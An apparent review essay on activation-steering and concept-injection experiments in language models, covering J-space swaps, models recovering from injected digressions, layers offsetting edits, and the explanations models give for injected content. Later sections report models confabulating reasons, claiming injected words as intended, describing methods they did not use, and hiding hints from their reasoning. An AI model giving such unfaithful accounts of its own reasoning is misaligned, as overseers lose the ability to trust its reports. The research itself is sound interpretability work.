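| Multiple-choice exam questions | Writing sonnets |
| | Answering trivia questions |

With heavy suppression, Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. On the other impaired tasks, it did much worse than an intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Sonnet still wrote fluently. Its predictions in ordinary text remained plausible but became generic, as though it no longer had facts it would normally infer, such as a botanist's nationality.

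Anthropic lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that survive. That seems right for multiple-choice questions, which include the correct answer. But the trivia questions require the model to produce the fact itself, and performance on them fell sharply, so recall without answer choices is less reliable than the summary suggests.

The intervention reduced the model's performance on mathematics problems much less when the model wrote out its working than when it answered at once. The model can reread the written steps, so it depends less on holding them in its activations.

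The effect of suppressing a single concept also depended on the instruction. One sentence described a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a climb up a famous iron tower. When the researchers suppressed "France" in the earlier layers of the J-space, the model could still name the country. But when they told it to name a country that the sentence did not describe, it said France far more often than it did without the suppression. Across 63 such sentences, the rate of this mistake rose about fivefold. The model apparently needs an early representation of France to avoid naming it, even though it can name France without one.

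### Editing the parts of an antonym problem

In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues changed separate parts of a computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave the model prompts in English, French and Chinese that asked for the opposite of "small". Using the transcoder features from their work on rhymes, they identified separate groups of features for the operation (finding an opposite), the operand ("small") and the language. They then replaced one group at a time.

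| Change | Where the features are active | Resulting answer |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite to synonym | Middle layers, last token of the prompt | A word like "small", in the prompt's language |
| "Small" to "hot" | Early layers, the token for "small" | The opposite of "hot", in the prompt's language |
| One language to another | First few layers, last token of the prompt | The opposite of "small", in the new language |

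The new operation and operand features came from English prompts, but the model still answered the French and Chinese prompts in French and Chinese. It combined the injected content with the language of the surrounding text.

To get a synonym from a prompt that asked for an opposite, the researchers set the synonym features to six times their activation in a prompt that asked for a synonym. The answer began to change at about four times that activation in all three languages. At their natural level, the synonym features were too weak to override the request for an opposite.

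Gurnee and colleagues got a similar result in Sonnet 4.5 using J-lens vectors. They asked the model in Chinese for the opposite of "small", and the lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers. When they replaced these with "long" and "longer", the model's answer changed from the Chinese word for "big" to the one for "long".

### Why only one of the edits changes the output language

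Replacing early features made Haiku answer in another language, but swapping "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space did not stop Sonnet from writing in Spanish. The results probably differ because the edits change different information at different depths.

Haiku's language features respond to cues such as an opening quotation mark in a French text. They are active in the early layers, at the last token before the model writes its answer, and they feed later features that put the answer in a particular language. Replacing them changes the evidence that all later layers use about which language the text is in.

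The J-space swap comes later and changes the model's word for the language. The model needs that word, or something like it, to look up an author who wrote in the passage's language. Continuing the passage only requires choosing more Spanish words, and the cues for doing so can reach the output without passing through the J-space.

But the J-space can affect which language the model uses. The swap turned "Hola" into "Bonjour" because that question required the model to look up the language. The word "Chinese" appeared in the lens during the Chinese antonym problem, and Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model uses this word to choose which language to translate its answer into. Suppressing the J-space also harmed translation.

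The two experiments also used different models, and a whole passage of Spanish gives much stronger evidence for Spanish than a one-line prompt does. Making both edits to the same passages in one model would show how much the results depend on the kind of edit and how much on the amount of text.

### A word injected over a sentence

A swap replaces part of what the model has computed about the text. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested what happens when an unrelated concept is added without replacing anything. He gave Claude models one of 50 plain sentences, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly." While the model read the sentence, he injected the vector for a word such as "bread" only over the sentence's tokens.

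In one version of the prompt, the model had to say what word it thought about when it read the line, and in the other it had to repeat the line. To score the named word, another Claude model picked the closest match from a list of ten words that included the injected one, so guessing would succeed about 10% of the time. The repetition counted as correct only if the whole line appeared in the reply.

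The production models in the study ranged from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.1. Every model performed well above chance, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. The models could name the injected word and could still copy the sentence, so the injection had not overwritten the text. The word and the sentence were both available from the same tokens, and the instruction determined which one the model wrote.

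As in the bread recipe, the amount of choice each task leaves may explain much of this. Copying determines nearly every word, while almost any word can answer the other question. The injection also enters at one layer, so earlier layers process the sentence normally, and attention can copy the words from there.

Lindsey presents the experiment as a test of whether models can tell injected "thoughts" from text. Naming the injected word is weak evidence of this on its own, because the injection might just make the word more likely, a possibility he acknowledges for similar open questions. It would take a separate test to show whether a model can recognise that someone has injected a concept.

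### How far these results extend

Most of the J-space evidence comes from Anthropic's own models, but outside researchers have begun to try the lens on open ones. Neuronpedia's interactive demo, *jacobian lens*, shows "spiders" at the top of the lens output when a Qwen model answers the question about webs, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example. Both mainly demonstrate reading the lens, which is easier than using it to change an answer. A broader attempt on four Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, reproduced five of the paper's six main findings, most clearly in the largest model.

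The LessWrong post *J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* reports a negative result on a much older model. This doesn't contradict the findings in Claude, because Gurnee and colleagues studied large models and say they don't know whether small ones have an equally rich J-space, or one at all.

They compare the J-space to the global workspace, from a neuroscience theory that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised systems. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, gave feedback on earlier versions of the paper. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* concludes that the lens is finding something significant whether or not the comparison holds, but warns that it is easy to read too much into explanations devised after the results are known. The swap results don't depend on the comparison, since the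 swaps measure only whether an answer changes.

The lens is also limited to concepts with one-token names, so a failed swap may mean that it had no good vector for the concept. For example, it shows "blackmail" only as the fragment "black". As a partial remedy, Gurnee and colleagues built vectors for longer words from passages where those words would come next. They used these vectors to replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven in a question about the nationality of *Swan Lake*'s composer, and the model's answer changed from Russian to German.

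The choice of tasks is harder to correct for. Gurnee and colleagues picked tasks that seemed clearly automatic, such as continuing a passage, or clearly flexible, such as using the passage's language to find an author. For most other tasks, they cannot predict whether a change in the J-space will affect the result. They also suggest that one could define a task as automatic if it doesn't need the J-space. The claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space would then be true by definition, and researchers would still have to test each new task to see how it responds to a swap.

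## Returning to the topic while the injection continues

The swap experiments scored short answers, so the model had no chance to write something wrong and then change course. In a longer reply, a model that has written two paragraphs about an injected concept can drop it and answer the question, even while researchers keep adding the vector at every new token.

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues call a model's return to the topic during injection endogenous steering resistance. They released the paper in February 2026 and later presented it at the machine learning conference ICML. Their controls separate the influence of the injection from the influence of the text already written, which most steering experiments don't do.

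### How the test works

The researchers gave five models 38 everyday requests, such as explaining how to add two fractions, fold a fitted sheet or write a resume. Without an injection, the models' average scores were between 88 and 92 out of 100.

For each trial, the researchers picked a sparse autoencoder feature at random and added its direction to the residual stream at one layer, at every token of the reply. They excluded the 100 features most active in the model's normal reply, so the injected concept was unrelated to the topic. They also excluded features with abstract labels, because a digression about Hawaiian tourism is easier to recognise than a slight change in tone.

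The researchers tuned the injection strength separately for each feature so that the model's first attempts at an answer scored about 30 out of 100 on average. Every model therefore starts from a similar level of failure, however strong the injection has to be. Most first attempts either stay largely on topic or go completely wrong, so few score near that average.

A judge model, Claude Haiku 4.5, divided each reply into attempts and scored each attempt on how well it answered the request and avoided the injected topic. The judge counted a new attempt only where the reply explicitly started over, with words such as "Let me try again". A reply counted as a recovery if its last attempt scored higher than its first.

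### From body positions back to probability

In the paper's main example, Llama 3.3 70B was asked to explain how to calculate probability while a feature representing lists of human body positions was injected. It first wrote that there are several methods, "depending on the position of the body". In the standing method, a person crosses their arms, closes their eyes and counts each "ting" or "zap" in the body. The count is supposedly proportional to the probability of the event. The model then described a sitting method.

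The judge gave this opening 0, even though it keeps the form of a good answer, with a list of methods, instructions for each one, and a claim about proportionality that links the positions to probability.

The model then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!", stated that the methods were not real, apologised, and described probability as a branch of mathematics. Its new list started with counting the possible outcomes. This attempt scored 75, although the injection was as strong as before.

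The second attempt lost marks because it brought in Snell's law, which relates the angles at which light enters and leaves a material. McKenzie and colleagues attribute this to the continuing injection, which is plausible, although optics has no obvious connection to sitting or standing. The vector may have disrupted the model's choice of examples without introducing the concept it was labelled with.

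### How often models recover

Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 replies, and the later attempt was better in about half of those (3.8% of all replies). The four smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and the 2, 9 and 27 billion parameter versions of Gemma 2, restarted in at most 1.2% of replies and improved in under 1%. When four other judge models graded a sample of the replies, Llama 3.3 70B was again well ahead.

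None of the models restarted in 7,892 replies without an injection, so they don't habitually interrupt themselves on questions like these. But those replies contained no digression to correct, so the comparison can't show whether a restart is a response to the altered activations or to the strange text that results.

Llama 3.3 70B also recovered from injected vectors built from its activations on random Wikipedia titles, so recovery doesn't depend on using autoencoder features. It recovered in 3.6% of 278 replies, which is only about ten but close to the original rate.

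The strength of the injection matters more. When the researchers tried ten strengths on Llama 3.3 70B, recovery was most common slightly below the usual setting. A weaker injection rarely pulls the reply off topic, and a much stronger one makes the text too repetitive for a coherent second attempt. Restarts peaked at 2.7% and recoveries at 1.0%, lower than in the main experiment because the researchers no longer tuned the strength to each feature. With about 226 replies per strength, the peaks are only around six restarts and two recoveries, so the strength at which they occur is only approximate.

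Prompting the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic had a much larger effect. Restarts in Llama 3.3 70B rose from 7.4% to 31.7%, and recoveries from 3.8% to 14.8%. The instruction did not make the model better at resisting the injection, since first attempts were no better than before and still only about half of the restarts helped.

McKenzie and colleagues infer that prompting enhances self-monitoring circuits the model already has. A simpler possible explanation is that the instruction describes a digression and how to respond to it, so once the reply contains one, the prompt itself makes a restart a likely continuation.

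### Reading the digression is enough to trigger a restart

To test whether the model needs the altered activations to restart, the researchers kept the off-topic words but removed the injection. They placed the opening of a steered reply at the start of a new one, a technique called prefilling, and had the model continue without steering. The model processed the pasted words afresh, so its stored activations contained no trace of the earlier injection.

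| Condition | Replies | Restarted | Restarts that improved the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No injection, 500 characters of off-topic text | 200 | 7.0% | About 95% |
| No injection, 1,100 characters | 192 | 13.5% | About 95% |
| No injection, 1,500 characters | 177 | 11.3% | About 95% |
| No injection, 2,000 characters | 109 | 11.9% | About 95% |
| Injection throughout, no pasted text | Not reported | 2–3% | About 50% |

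The model restarted more often without the injection than with it, so it can start again just by reading its own bad answer, without detecting any change to its activations. The lay summary of *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* on the ICML website also attributes many restarts to the model reading its off-topic text.

The injection seems to hinder recovery at two points. Before a restart, it makes words about body positions more likely, which leaves less probability for "Wait". After a restart, it still affects the new answer, which would explain why only about half of the steered restarts helped.

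The restart rates are harder to compare than the success rates. The steered figure of 2–3% is below the 7.4% in the main experiment because the researchers needed long off-topic openings to paste, which ruled out prompts where the model had corrected itself early. They also didn't keep separate steered figures for each opening length. If the fair comparison were 7.4%, the shortest pasted openings would show no increase. Even so, the control shows that text alone can cause a restart, since there was no injection left to detect.

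Even without interference, the model rarely rejected a useless answer. When given up to 2,000 characters of one, it explicitly started over less than one time in seven.

### What keeps the second attempt on topic

After the model restarts its answer, the injected vector still makes words about the unrelated concept more likely. But the latest text now includes a statement that the previous answer was wrong and the start of a proper one, which makes on-topic words more likely. This new text might be enough to keep the reply on topic.

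McKenzie and colleagues tested this with 447 replies in which Llama 3.3 70B corrected itself. They compared the text after the correction with what the model wrote from two other starting points under the same kind of injection. A simpler judge scored only the relevance of each continuation, so these scores are not comparable with the earlier ones.

| Text before the continuation | Relevance score |
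|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.7 |
| An on-topic opening written without steering, as long as the text after the model's correction | 30.4 |
| The model's own digression and correction | 54.5 |

An ordinary on-topic opening raised the score by about 22 points, and the model's own correction raised it by about 46. Recent on-topic text therefore accounts for roughly half of the improvement from the correction.

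The belief model in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* can put that half into numbers, because the effects of the injection and the text add up in log odds:

log odds = starting log odds + shift from the injection + evidence from the text

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "body positions" has log-odds of −3 after a request about probability, and that the injection adds 5. The total is 2, which corresponds to a probability of 88%. If a few on-topic sentences then contribute −3, the total falls to −1 and the probability to 27%. The injected concept can therefore go from likely to unlikely quite suddenly after a modest amount of text, even though the injection stays constant.

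The researchers tested this account mainly on Llama 3.1 8B's yes-or-no answers to questions about personality, varying the injection strength and giving the model up to 128 example answers. The account's predictions correlated with the model's behaviour at 0.98 on held-out data, but those answers were only one word long. In a longer reply, every sentence about body positions should count as evidence for more of the same, so the account better explains why a corrected reply stays on topic than why the model corrects itself at all. To correct itself, the model must also have learned that people who answer a question with nonsense sometimes retract it.

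The other half of the improvement has several possible explanations. A correction such as "These methods are not real" may give the model stronger evidence about what to avoid than a generic opening does, because it explicitly rejects the earlier content. An ordinary first paragraph about probability doesn't mention body positions. The restart may also activate internal features that help the model stay on topic, or the model may use the injected vector to identify what to suppress. McKenzie and colleagues raise all of these possibilities but can't yet distinguish them.

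Selection could also account for part of the gap. The 54.5 comes from replies selected because the model had corrected itself, and possibly because the correction had worked. The other two conditions used fresh continuations, including any that went badly. Generating several new continuations from each correction, with the injection still on, would remove this advantage. Replacing the model's apology with one written by someone else would then test whether the wording is what matters.

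### Features linked to restarting

The researchers also looked inside Llama 3.3 70B for features that contribute to recovery. They shuffled its normal replies to the 38 requests, so that a question about fractions might be followed by advice on ironing. They then compared activations on the matched and mismatched pairs and identified 26 candidate features.

Setting all 26 features to zero during steering cut restarts from 7.4% to 5.5% and recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%. First attempts scored about the same. When the researchers instead set random, similarly active features to zero, recoveries rose to 4.2%, a change within the margin of error. The reduction therefore isn't a general effect of zeroing active features.

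The function of the 26 features is less clear. The February version of the paper called the result evidence for "dedicated internal consistency-checking circuits". The later version makes a weaker claim because the set is so mixed. Around half of the features are not clearly more active on mismatched text, and some are more active on matched text. Their labels include document formatting, hesitation, and expressions of dismay at a mistake. Removing the dismay features might make the model less able to write an apology but no less able to detect the problem.

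A test on 20 new prompts was inconclusive. The model recovered in 12 of 239 replies normally and in 9 of 238 with all 26 features removed. Removing only the 18 features that were more active on mismatched text left 8 recoveries, and removing only the other 8 left 7. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. In the main experiment, three quarters of the restarts still occurred with the features removed, so most of the mechanism must be outside these features.

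In 146 replies where the model corrected itself, the features were on average 4.4 times as active during the digression as in replies that needed no correction. Their activity began to change before the model wrote any words of correction. Both this change and the correction could be responses to the off-topic text, so the timing doesn't show that the features caused the correction.

### Training a model to correct itself

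McKenzie and colleagues next tried to train Llama 3.1 8B to return to the topic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote examples that began off topic, admitted the error and then answered properly. In one, an explanation of adding fractions switches to Roman aqueducts, then apologises and returns to common denominators. The researchers did not train the model on the off-topic part of each example, so it learned to produce the correction but not the digression.

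The model restarted more often under steering when the training data contained more of these examples, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed flat. In their summary on AE Studio's website, McKenzie and colleagues report that recoveries rose from 0.4% to 18.3% of replies. In one passage they write that the model learned how to succeed at recovery, but the flat success rate contradicts this, and recoveries rose because the model tried more often.

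None of this training took place with an injection running. JacoDuToit's *steer-full_3b* describes an adapter for a small Qwen 2.5 model whose training injected vectors as the model wrote and rewarded it for reproducing the answers it gives without them. Measuring recovery in such a model would help show whether the flat success rate reflects a limit of the model or of the training.

Training a model to report injections doesn't seem to protect it from their influence. In *Steering Awareness*, models trained to detect steering became 4 to 25 percentage points easier to steer on PopQA, a set of trivia questions.

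### Recovery without an announcement

The 3.8% figure includes only recoveries that are explicit in the reply. A reply might open with two sentences about standing and sitting, then move on to counting outcomes and never mention the body again. The model would have returned to the topic while the injection continued, but the judge would count one attempt and record no recovery.

To count such cases, McKenzie and colleagues built another judge that scored replies from 0 to 10 for any shift from off-topic to on-topic text. They checked it against a person's ratings of 40 replies. The person's ratings averaged only 3.3 for the replies that the judge scored 8 or higher. The judge had given high scores to replies that were never off topic, replies written entirely in another language, and replies in which a mild intrusion continued to the end. The researchers therefore didn't use its scores as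 evidence, and the rate of unannounced recovery remains unknown.

Some replies may need no recovery because the injection never takes over. If every first attempt scored either 90 or 0, an average of 26 would mean that about 29% of replies stayed on topic from the start. The real scores vary more, but they do cluster at the extremes. This kind of resistance might be much more common than visible restarts, and the restart rate doesn't measure it.

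### How later layers counteract a change

A model can also offset a change to its activations before it writes a word. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family as it completed factual statements, such as one about which sport the baseball player Honus Wagner played. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on an unrelated prompt and measured how the later layers responded.

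When a layer was knocked out, a later attention layer often contributed more to the right answer than it normally would. Some late MLPs, which usually lower the leading word's score, lowered it less. In the middle of the network, where the effect was strongest, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. For example, if a layer normally adds 2 points to the score of "baseball", knocking it out would lower the word's final score by only about 0.6 points.

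McGrath and colleagues removed information that the model needed. Other experiments suggest that models also partly counteract the addition of information they don't need, as in an injection. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) followed an injected vector through the network and found that its component in the residual stream shrank roughly exponentially, while the stream as a whole moved back towards its usual direction.

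In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a possible cause in ordinary processing. In five of the seven model families they examined, each layer tends to write a vector that partly opposes what the previous layer has just written. When they increased a layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly, but this response began to weaken once the output exceeded double its usual size. They suggest that steering may need very large strengths because it has to exceed what the next layer can correct. The correction cancels some directions almost completely and strengthens others, so how much of a concept vector survives should depend on its direction.

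*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports a result that limits what we can conclude here. The researchers added a vector at one layer and subtracted it at a later one. In all 14 cases they tested, the steering effect disappeared unless they subtracted the vector late in the network. Before then, the model had apparently not turned the vector into a separate representation that could produce the effect without it. The test doesn't measure how much of the vector remained, because subtracting the full vector from a stream that had already lost part of it would push the stream in the opposite direction.

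Compensation between layers can explain why an injection is weaker than its size suggests, but not why the model restarts. The researchers add the same vector at every token, and the later layers can offset some of it each time. Something has to change between the sitting method and "Wait, I made a mistake!", and the most obvious change is in the text. Compensation could still help, since a weakened injection takes less text to outweigh.

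Steering methods can also be designed to prevent the compensation. *CircuitSteer* (2026) adds matching vectors at several layers so that the stream can't drift back between them. McKenzie's team injected at only one layer, and nobody knows whether Llama 3.3 70B would still recover if the injection were repeated at later layers.

### Whether larger models resist injections better

The largest of the five models recovered most often, and an older study also points to size. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, steered Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters towards or away from refusing harmful requests. The larger the model, the less steering changed its choice between two given answers. They fitted the peak effect y to the size x, in billions of parameters:

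y = 0.081 + 2.4·e^(−0.42x)

This gives about 0.21 for the smallest model, 0.09 for the middle one and 0.08 for the largest. Nearly all of the decline comes between 7 and 13 billion parameters. The curve also has three adjustable numbers and only three models to fit, so its close match to the data is weak evidence about other sizes.

Ali and colleagues suspect that larger models "drown out" the vector because they do more computation after it enters. As an invented example, suppose each later layer removes 5% of what remains of the vector. Llama 3.1 8B has 13 layers after the injection point McKenzie's team used, which would leave 51% of the vector, while Llama 3.3 70B has 47, which would leave 9%.

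That could make a large model harder to push off topic, but it can't directly explain why the model returns to the topic more often. In the recovery experiment, the researchers adjusted the injection strength until first attempts were about equally bad in every model. Llama 3.3 70B's advantage is therefore more likely to involve how it responds to a bad answer after writing it. The self-monitoring instruction also increased restarts more in the larger models, which fits this reading.

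The evidence that steering is weaker in larger models is also inconsistent. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) found clear steering effects in all five models it tested with 24 to 72 billion parameters, and no detectable trend with size in Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion. The effect of steering also depends on the layer. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), steering Gemma 2 2B at layer 22 made it place Big Ben in Paris, but steering at layer 13 had no effect. A comparison between model sizes can therefore mislead if the injection layer works well in one model and poorly in another.

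The recovery study has this weakness too. The researchers injected 41% of the way through Llama 3.3 70B and between 48% and 62% of the way through the other models. They chose the earlier layer for the largest model after finding that it gave better results, and they suspect that injecting earlier leaves the model more computation to correct the change. Gemma 2 27B is the most useful comparison, because the researchers injected at 48% and picked whichever of two layers produced more recoveries. It still recovered in under 1% of replies. But it comes from another family with different training, and its autoencoder was trained on the base model rather than the chat version. The study's one large Llama model is too little evidence for a general rule about size.

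No one appears to have published a repeat of the experiment on a model released in 2026. The nearest evidence comes from reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) steered two of them on a test of tool use. Steering towards a decision changed each model's choice more than half of the time, and the model usually wrote a justification to match. In some other cases, a model wrote a longer deliberation but kept its original decision.

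Repeating the recovery test on reasoning models would require a new baseline, because these models often write "wait" and revise their work even without an injection. A restart would therefore no longer be a sign that something had gone wrong. Researchers would have to compare how often the model restarts with and without the vector, and check whether the text after a restart stays free of the injected concept.

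## Explanations models give for injected content

Llama 3.3 70B rarely retracted what it had written under injection. A model that keeps the injected content sometimes gives a reason for it, as Golden Gate Claude did when it said a pelican had suspension cables. A model can invent any reason for a pet's name, but its reasons for an answer about computer code are easier to check, and some give clues about what the injection changed.

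### A product explained as a sum

Templeton and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that is active on the names of functions that add numbers. It responds to a function called "bar" when the code defines "bar" as an addition, but not when it is defined as a multiplication. It even responds when "bar" only calls another function that adds.

The researchers asked the model for the output of a short program that multiplies 1 by 2. Normally, the model went through the program line by line and concluded that the output was 2. When the researchers clamped the addition feature at 5 times its maximum, the model answered 3 straight away. It then explained that the function takes two arguments "and returns their sum", although the prompt still contained the multiplication sign, and followed the 3 through the remaining lines.

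There are at least three accounts of where that explanation came from.

| Account | Source of "returns their sum" |
|---|---|
| Changed input | The clamp makes the model process the function as one that adds, so it answers and explains correctly for the wrong function |
| Biased answer | The clamp makes "3" more likely, and the model then writes an explanation that fits the 3 already in its reply |
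| Generic explanation | The model writes the kind of explanation that usually follows such a question, whatever produced its answer |

Templeton and colleagues favour the changed-input account, describing the model as "tricked" into believing that the code asks for an addition. The feature's behaviour supports this account, because the feature tracks what a function does and is among the ten that contribute most when the model processes code that adds.

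The generic account cannot fully explain this example, because the prompt was the same with and without the clamp, and the usual explanation of this program mentions a product. The account could still explain why the reply covers the arguments, the variable and the print statement in the usual order.

The clamped reply's use of the word "sum" doesn't rule out a biased answer. The normal reply explained the code before giving the result, but the clamped reply gave the result first, so its explanation could be fitted to the 3. The obvious way to get 3 from 1 and 2 is to add them, so a model that had to justify a 3 might write "sum" even if it had processed the multiplication correctly. The clamp was also still active during the explanation, so it may have promoted the word "sum" directly.

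### Supplying the wrong answer without the injection

Researchers could test the two remaining accounts against each other by writing the answer into the reply themselves and letting the model write only the explanation. This is a prefill, like the pasted digressions in the recovery experiment.

| Test | If the clamp changed the input | If the clamp only biased the answer |
|---|---|---|
| No clamp, reply starts with "3" | The model corrects the 3 or describes a product | The model says the function returns a sum |
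| Clamp on, reply starts with "2" | The model says the function returns a sum, which doesn't fit the 2 | The model says the function returns a product |

The test without the clamp needs a fresh run so that no altered activations remain from the clamped run. The test with the clamp on is weaker because the clamp might promote "sum" while the model is explaining. A program whose wrong answer has several possible explanations would help, since a model defending the answer could then give any of them.

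The comparison Templeton and colleagues published for this example has only two conditions, clamp on and clamp off, and the model chooses its own answer in both. The comparison therefore can't distinguish a changed input from a biased answer.

The recovery experiment makes the biased-answer account plausible, because Llama 3.3 70B rarely retracted a pasted digression and a model may well go along with a wrong "3" in the same way. But a digression is not a claim that the model has to justify, and Claude 3 Sonnet might be quicker to correct a wrong number.

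### An error report for correct code

Templeton and colleagues also clamped a feature for errors in code. The feature is active on a misspelled variable name in Python, C or Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in English prose. It also responds to faults such as dividing by zero, so it seems to represent coding errors in general rather than one type.

The model received a Python session that defines a correct addition function and then calls it with 1 and 2. With the feature set to 3 times its maximum, the model printed an error report in the standard format. The report gave the error as "unsupported operand type(s) for +: 'int' and 'int'", which would mean that Python can't add two whole numbers.

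Python does use this message when a program tries to add incompatible things, such as a number and a piece of text. Here the model correctly identified 1 and 2 as whole numbers, which Python can add, so the message is absurd. The model also placed the error in a file called add.py, although the prompt shows someone typing into an interactive session. When it reported a real bug without the clamp, it used the label Python gives to typed input.

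All three accounts could be partly right here. The model may process the code as faulty, or the clamp may only raise the probability of the word "Traceback", which opens a Python error report. After that word, the format requires a location and an error type, and the model can supply typical ones. Only a fully generic account is ruled out, because the same prompt produced no error report without the clamp.

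The researchers then lowered the feature to −5 times its maximum and gave the model code with a real bug, the variable name "rihgt" in place of "right". The model normally reports that "rihgt" is undefined. With the feature lowered, it printed 3, the result the function would give if the name were correct. The model may no longer have detected the bug, or it may have detected it but become less likely to write an error report, leaving the number as the best alternative.

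When the researchers changed the prompt by adding the symbol that invites a new line of code, the model rewrote the whole function with "right" spelled correctly. If the clamp had simply made the model process the original function as correct, there would have been no need to define it again. The rewrite fits better with the clamp steering the model away from writing anything that contains or reports an error. This is only one example, and Templeton and colleagues warn that the behaviour is sensitive to the details of the prompt.

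### Claiming a word that someone else supplied

An experiment by Lindsey on Claude models includes the missing control. As in his test of naming and copying, he showed the model a plain sentence and asked what word came to mind, but this time he wrote the model's reply himself. For example, he put "bread" after a sentence about a painting that hung crookedly. He then asked the model whether it had meant to say that or had said it by accident.

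When asked about an out-of-place word that had been prefilled in their reply, models typically said that it was an accident. But when Lindsey injected the vector for "bread" over the tokens of a sentence about a painting, before the prefilled reply "bread", Claude Opus 4.1 said that it had meant the word. According to Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025), it claimed to have been thinking of a short story that appears nowhere in the conversation, where "bread" came after the line about the painting.

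Lindsey repeated the test with 50 random pairs of sentence and word, at five injection strengths and many layers. Another Claude model judged whether each reply claimed the word or disowned it. He compared the matching injection with three controls:

- With the word in the reply but no injection, the model usually disowned it. A word's presence in the reply was therefore not enough to make the model defend it.
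- With a vector for some other random word, the model disowned the supplied word more often than with the matching vector. The matching vector was therefore not just making the model more agreeable.
- With the matching vector injected over the later question instead of the sentence, there was no similar effect. The concept had to be present before the reply.

The effect was greatest when the concept was injected slightly past the middle of Opus 4.1. Injecting it about two thirds of the way through, at the layer where the model had been best at naming an injected word, didn't produce the effect. Lindsey takes this as a sign that the model uses different mechanisms to name a concept and to check whether it meant to write a word.

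Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 showed the largest effects, and many of the other models showed smaller ones. The smaller effects are weak evidence because Lindsey reports each model's largest reduction in disowning across all the layers and strengths he tried. With 50 trials, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the best of many settings will often show a small reduction even if the injection does nothing.

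These controls rule out the simplest form of the biased-answer account, because Lindsey supplied the word "bread" in every condition, so the injection did not produce it. They also rule out a purely generic explanation for the model's changed answer, since the visible text was the same with and without the injection. The explanation that fits best is that the injection changed the model's input. The stored activations for the sentence now include the concept of bread, so the word no longer seems out of place when the model refers back to the conversation.

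Lindsey suggests that the model compares the word with its earlier prediction of what it would say. The injection could also have made the sentence seem related to bread, in which case the model would accept the word without using any earlier prediction. In either case, the model could still have retained the words of the sentence, as his copying test showed.

Neither the vector nor the crooked painting is likely to have supplied the short story. Once the model had said it meant to write "bread", it needed some link between bread and the painting, and a half-remembered story can link almost anything. The injection may therefore explain why the model claimed the word, while ordinary text prediction may explain the reason it gave. One way to check would be to start the second reply with "Yes, I meant to say that because" and no injection. If the model then invented equally good stories, it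 would not need the vector to produce them.

We also don't know how often models invent such reasons. Lindsey scored only the first 20 tokens of each reply, which are enough to show whether the model claims it meant the word but often too few to include an explanation. The evidence for invented reasons is two longer examples. The model stated its explanation confidently in one. In the other, the "bread" example, it gave an explanation and then backed away from it, which Lindsey attributes to the model recognising how bizarre the explanation was.

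### False explanations without an injection

Models also give inaccurate explanations when nobody has altered their activations. In a 2025 study, Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it said it had used the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the one, then adding the tens.

The traced features showed a different process. One path through the network estimated the size of the sum, while another worked out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5. Combining the two gave 95. None of the traced steps involved carrying a one.

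This is a clear case of a generic explanation. People have written many descriptions of carrying the one, but probably very few of combining a rough estimate with a final digit. Unlike Sonnet's explanation of the multiplication program, this one describes a valid method and supports a correct answer, and its only error is that the model did not use that method.

Models can also leave out what influenced them. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) cites a 2025 study that put hints into test questions and found that reasoning models revealed using them in fewer than 20% of samples. A model that doesn't mention an injection when it explains itself is therefore behaving much as it does with influences it can read in the prompt. To show that injection makes explanations less reliable, researchers would need to compare explanations given after an injection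 with those the same model gives for its ordinary mistakes.

### Reasons that come before the answer

In the multiplication example, the model answered before explaining. Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a bias toward one answer has to act before the answer appears. *Therefore I am. I Think* tested this by injecting a vector for using a tool, such as a function that looks up the weather, throughout the prompt and the reply.

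One user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool changed the volume. Without the injection, the model Qwen3-4B answered that it couldn't play music. With the injection, it wrote that the request was about playing music, not volume, but then concluded that the correct action was to set the volume to 100.

Two other language models compared each steered reply with the normal one and put the difference into one of six categories. The table covers cases where the injection made a model use a tool and both of these judging models chose the same category. "Invented support" means the model made up a fact, a setting or a user's wish. "Dismissed an obstacle" means it mentioned a good reason not to use the tool and then discounted it.

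| Model and test | Changed decisions | Invented support | Dismissed an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 58 | 53 | 5 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 18 | 11 | 7 |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 38 | 21 | 16 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 47 | 23 | 20 |

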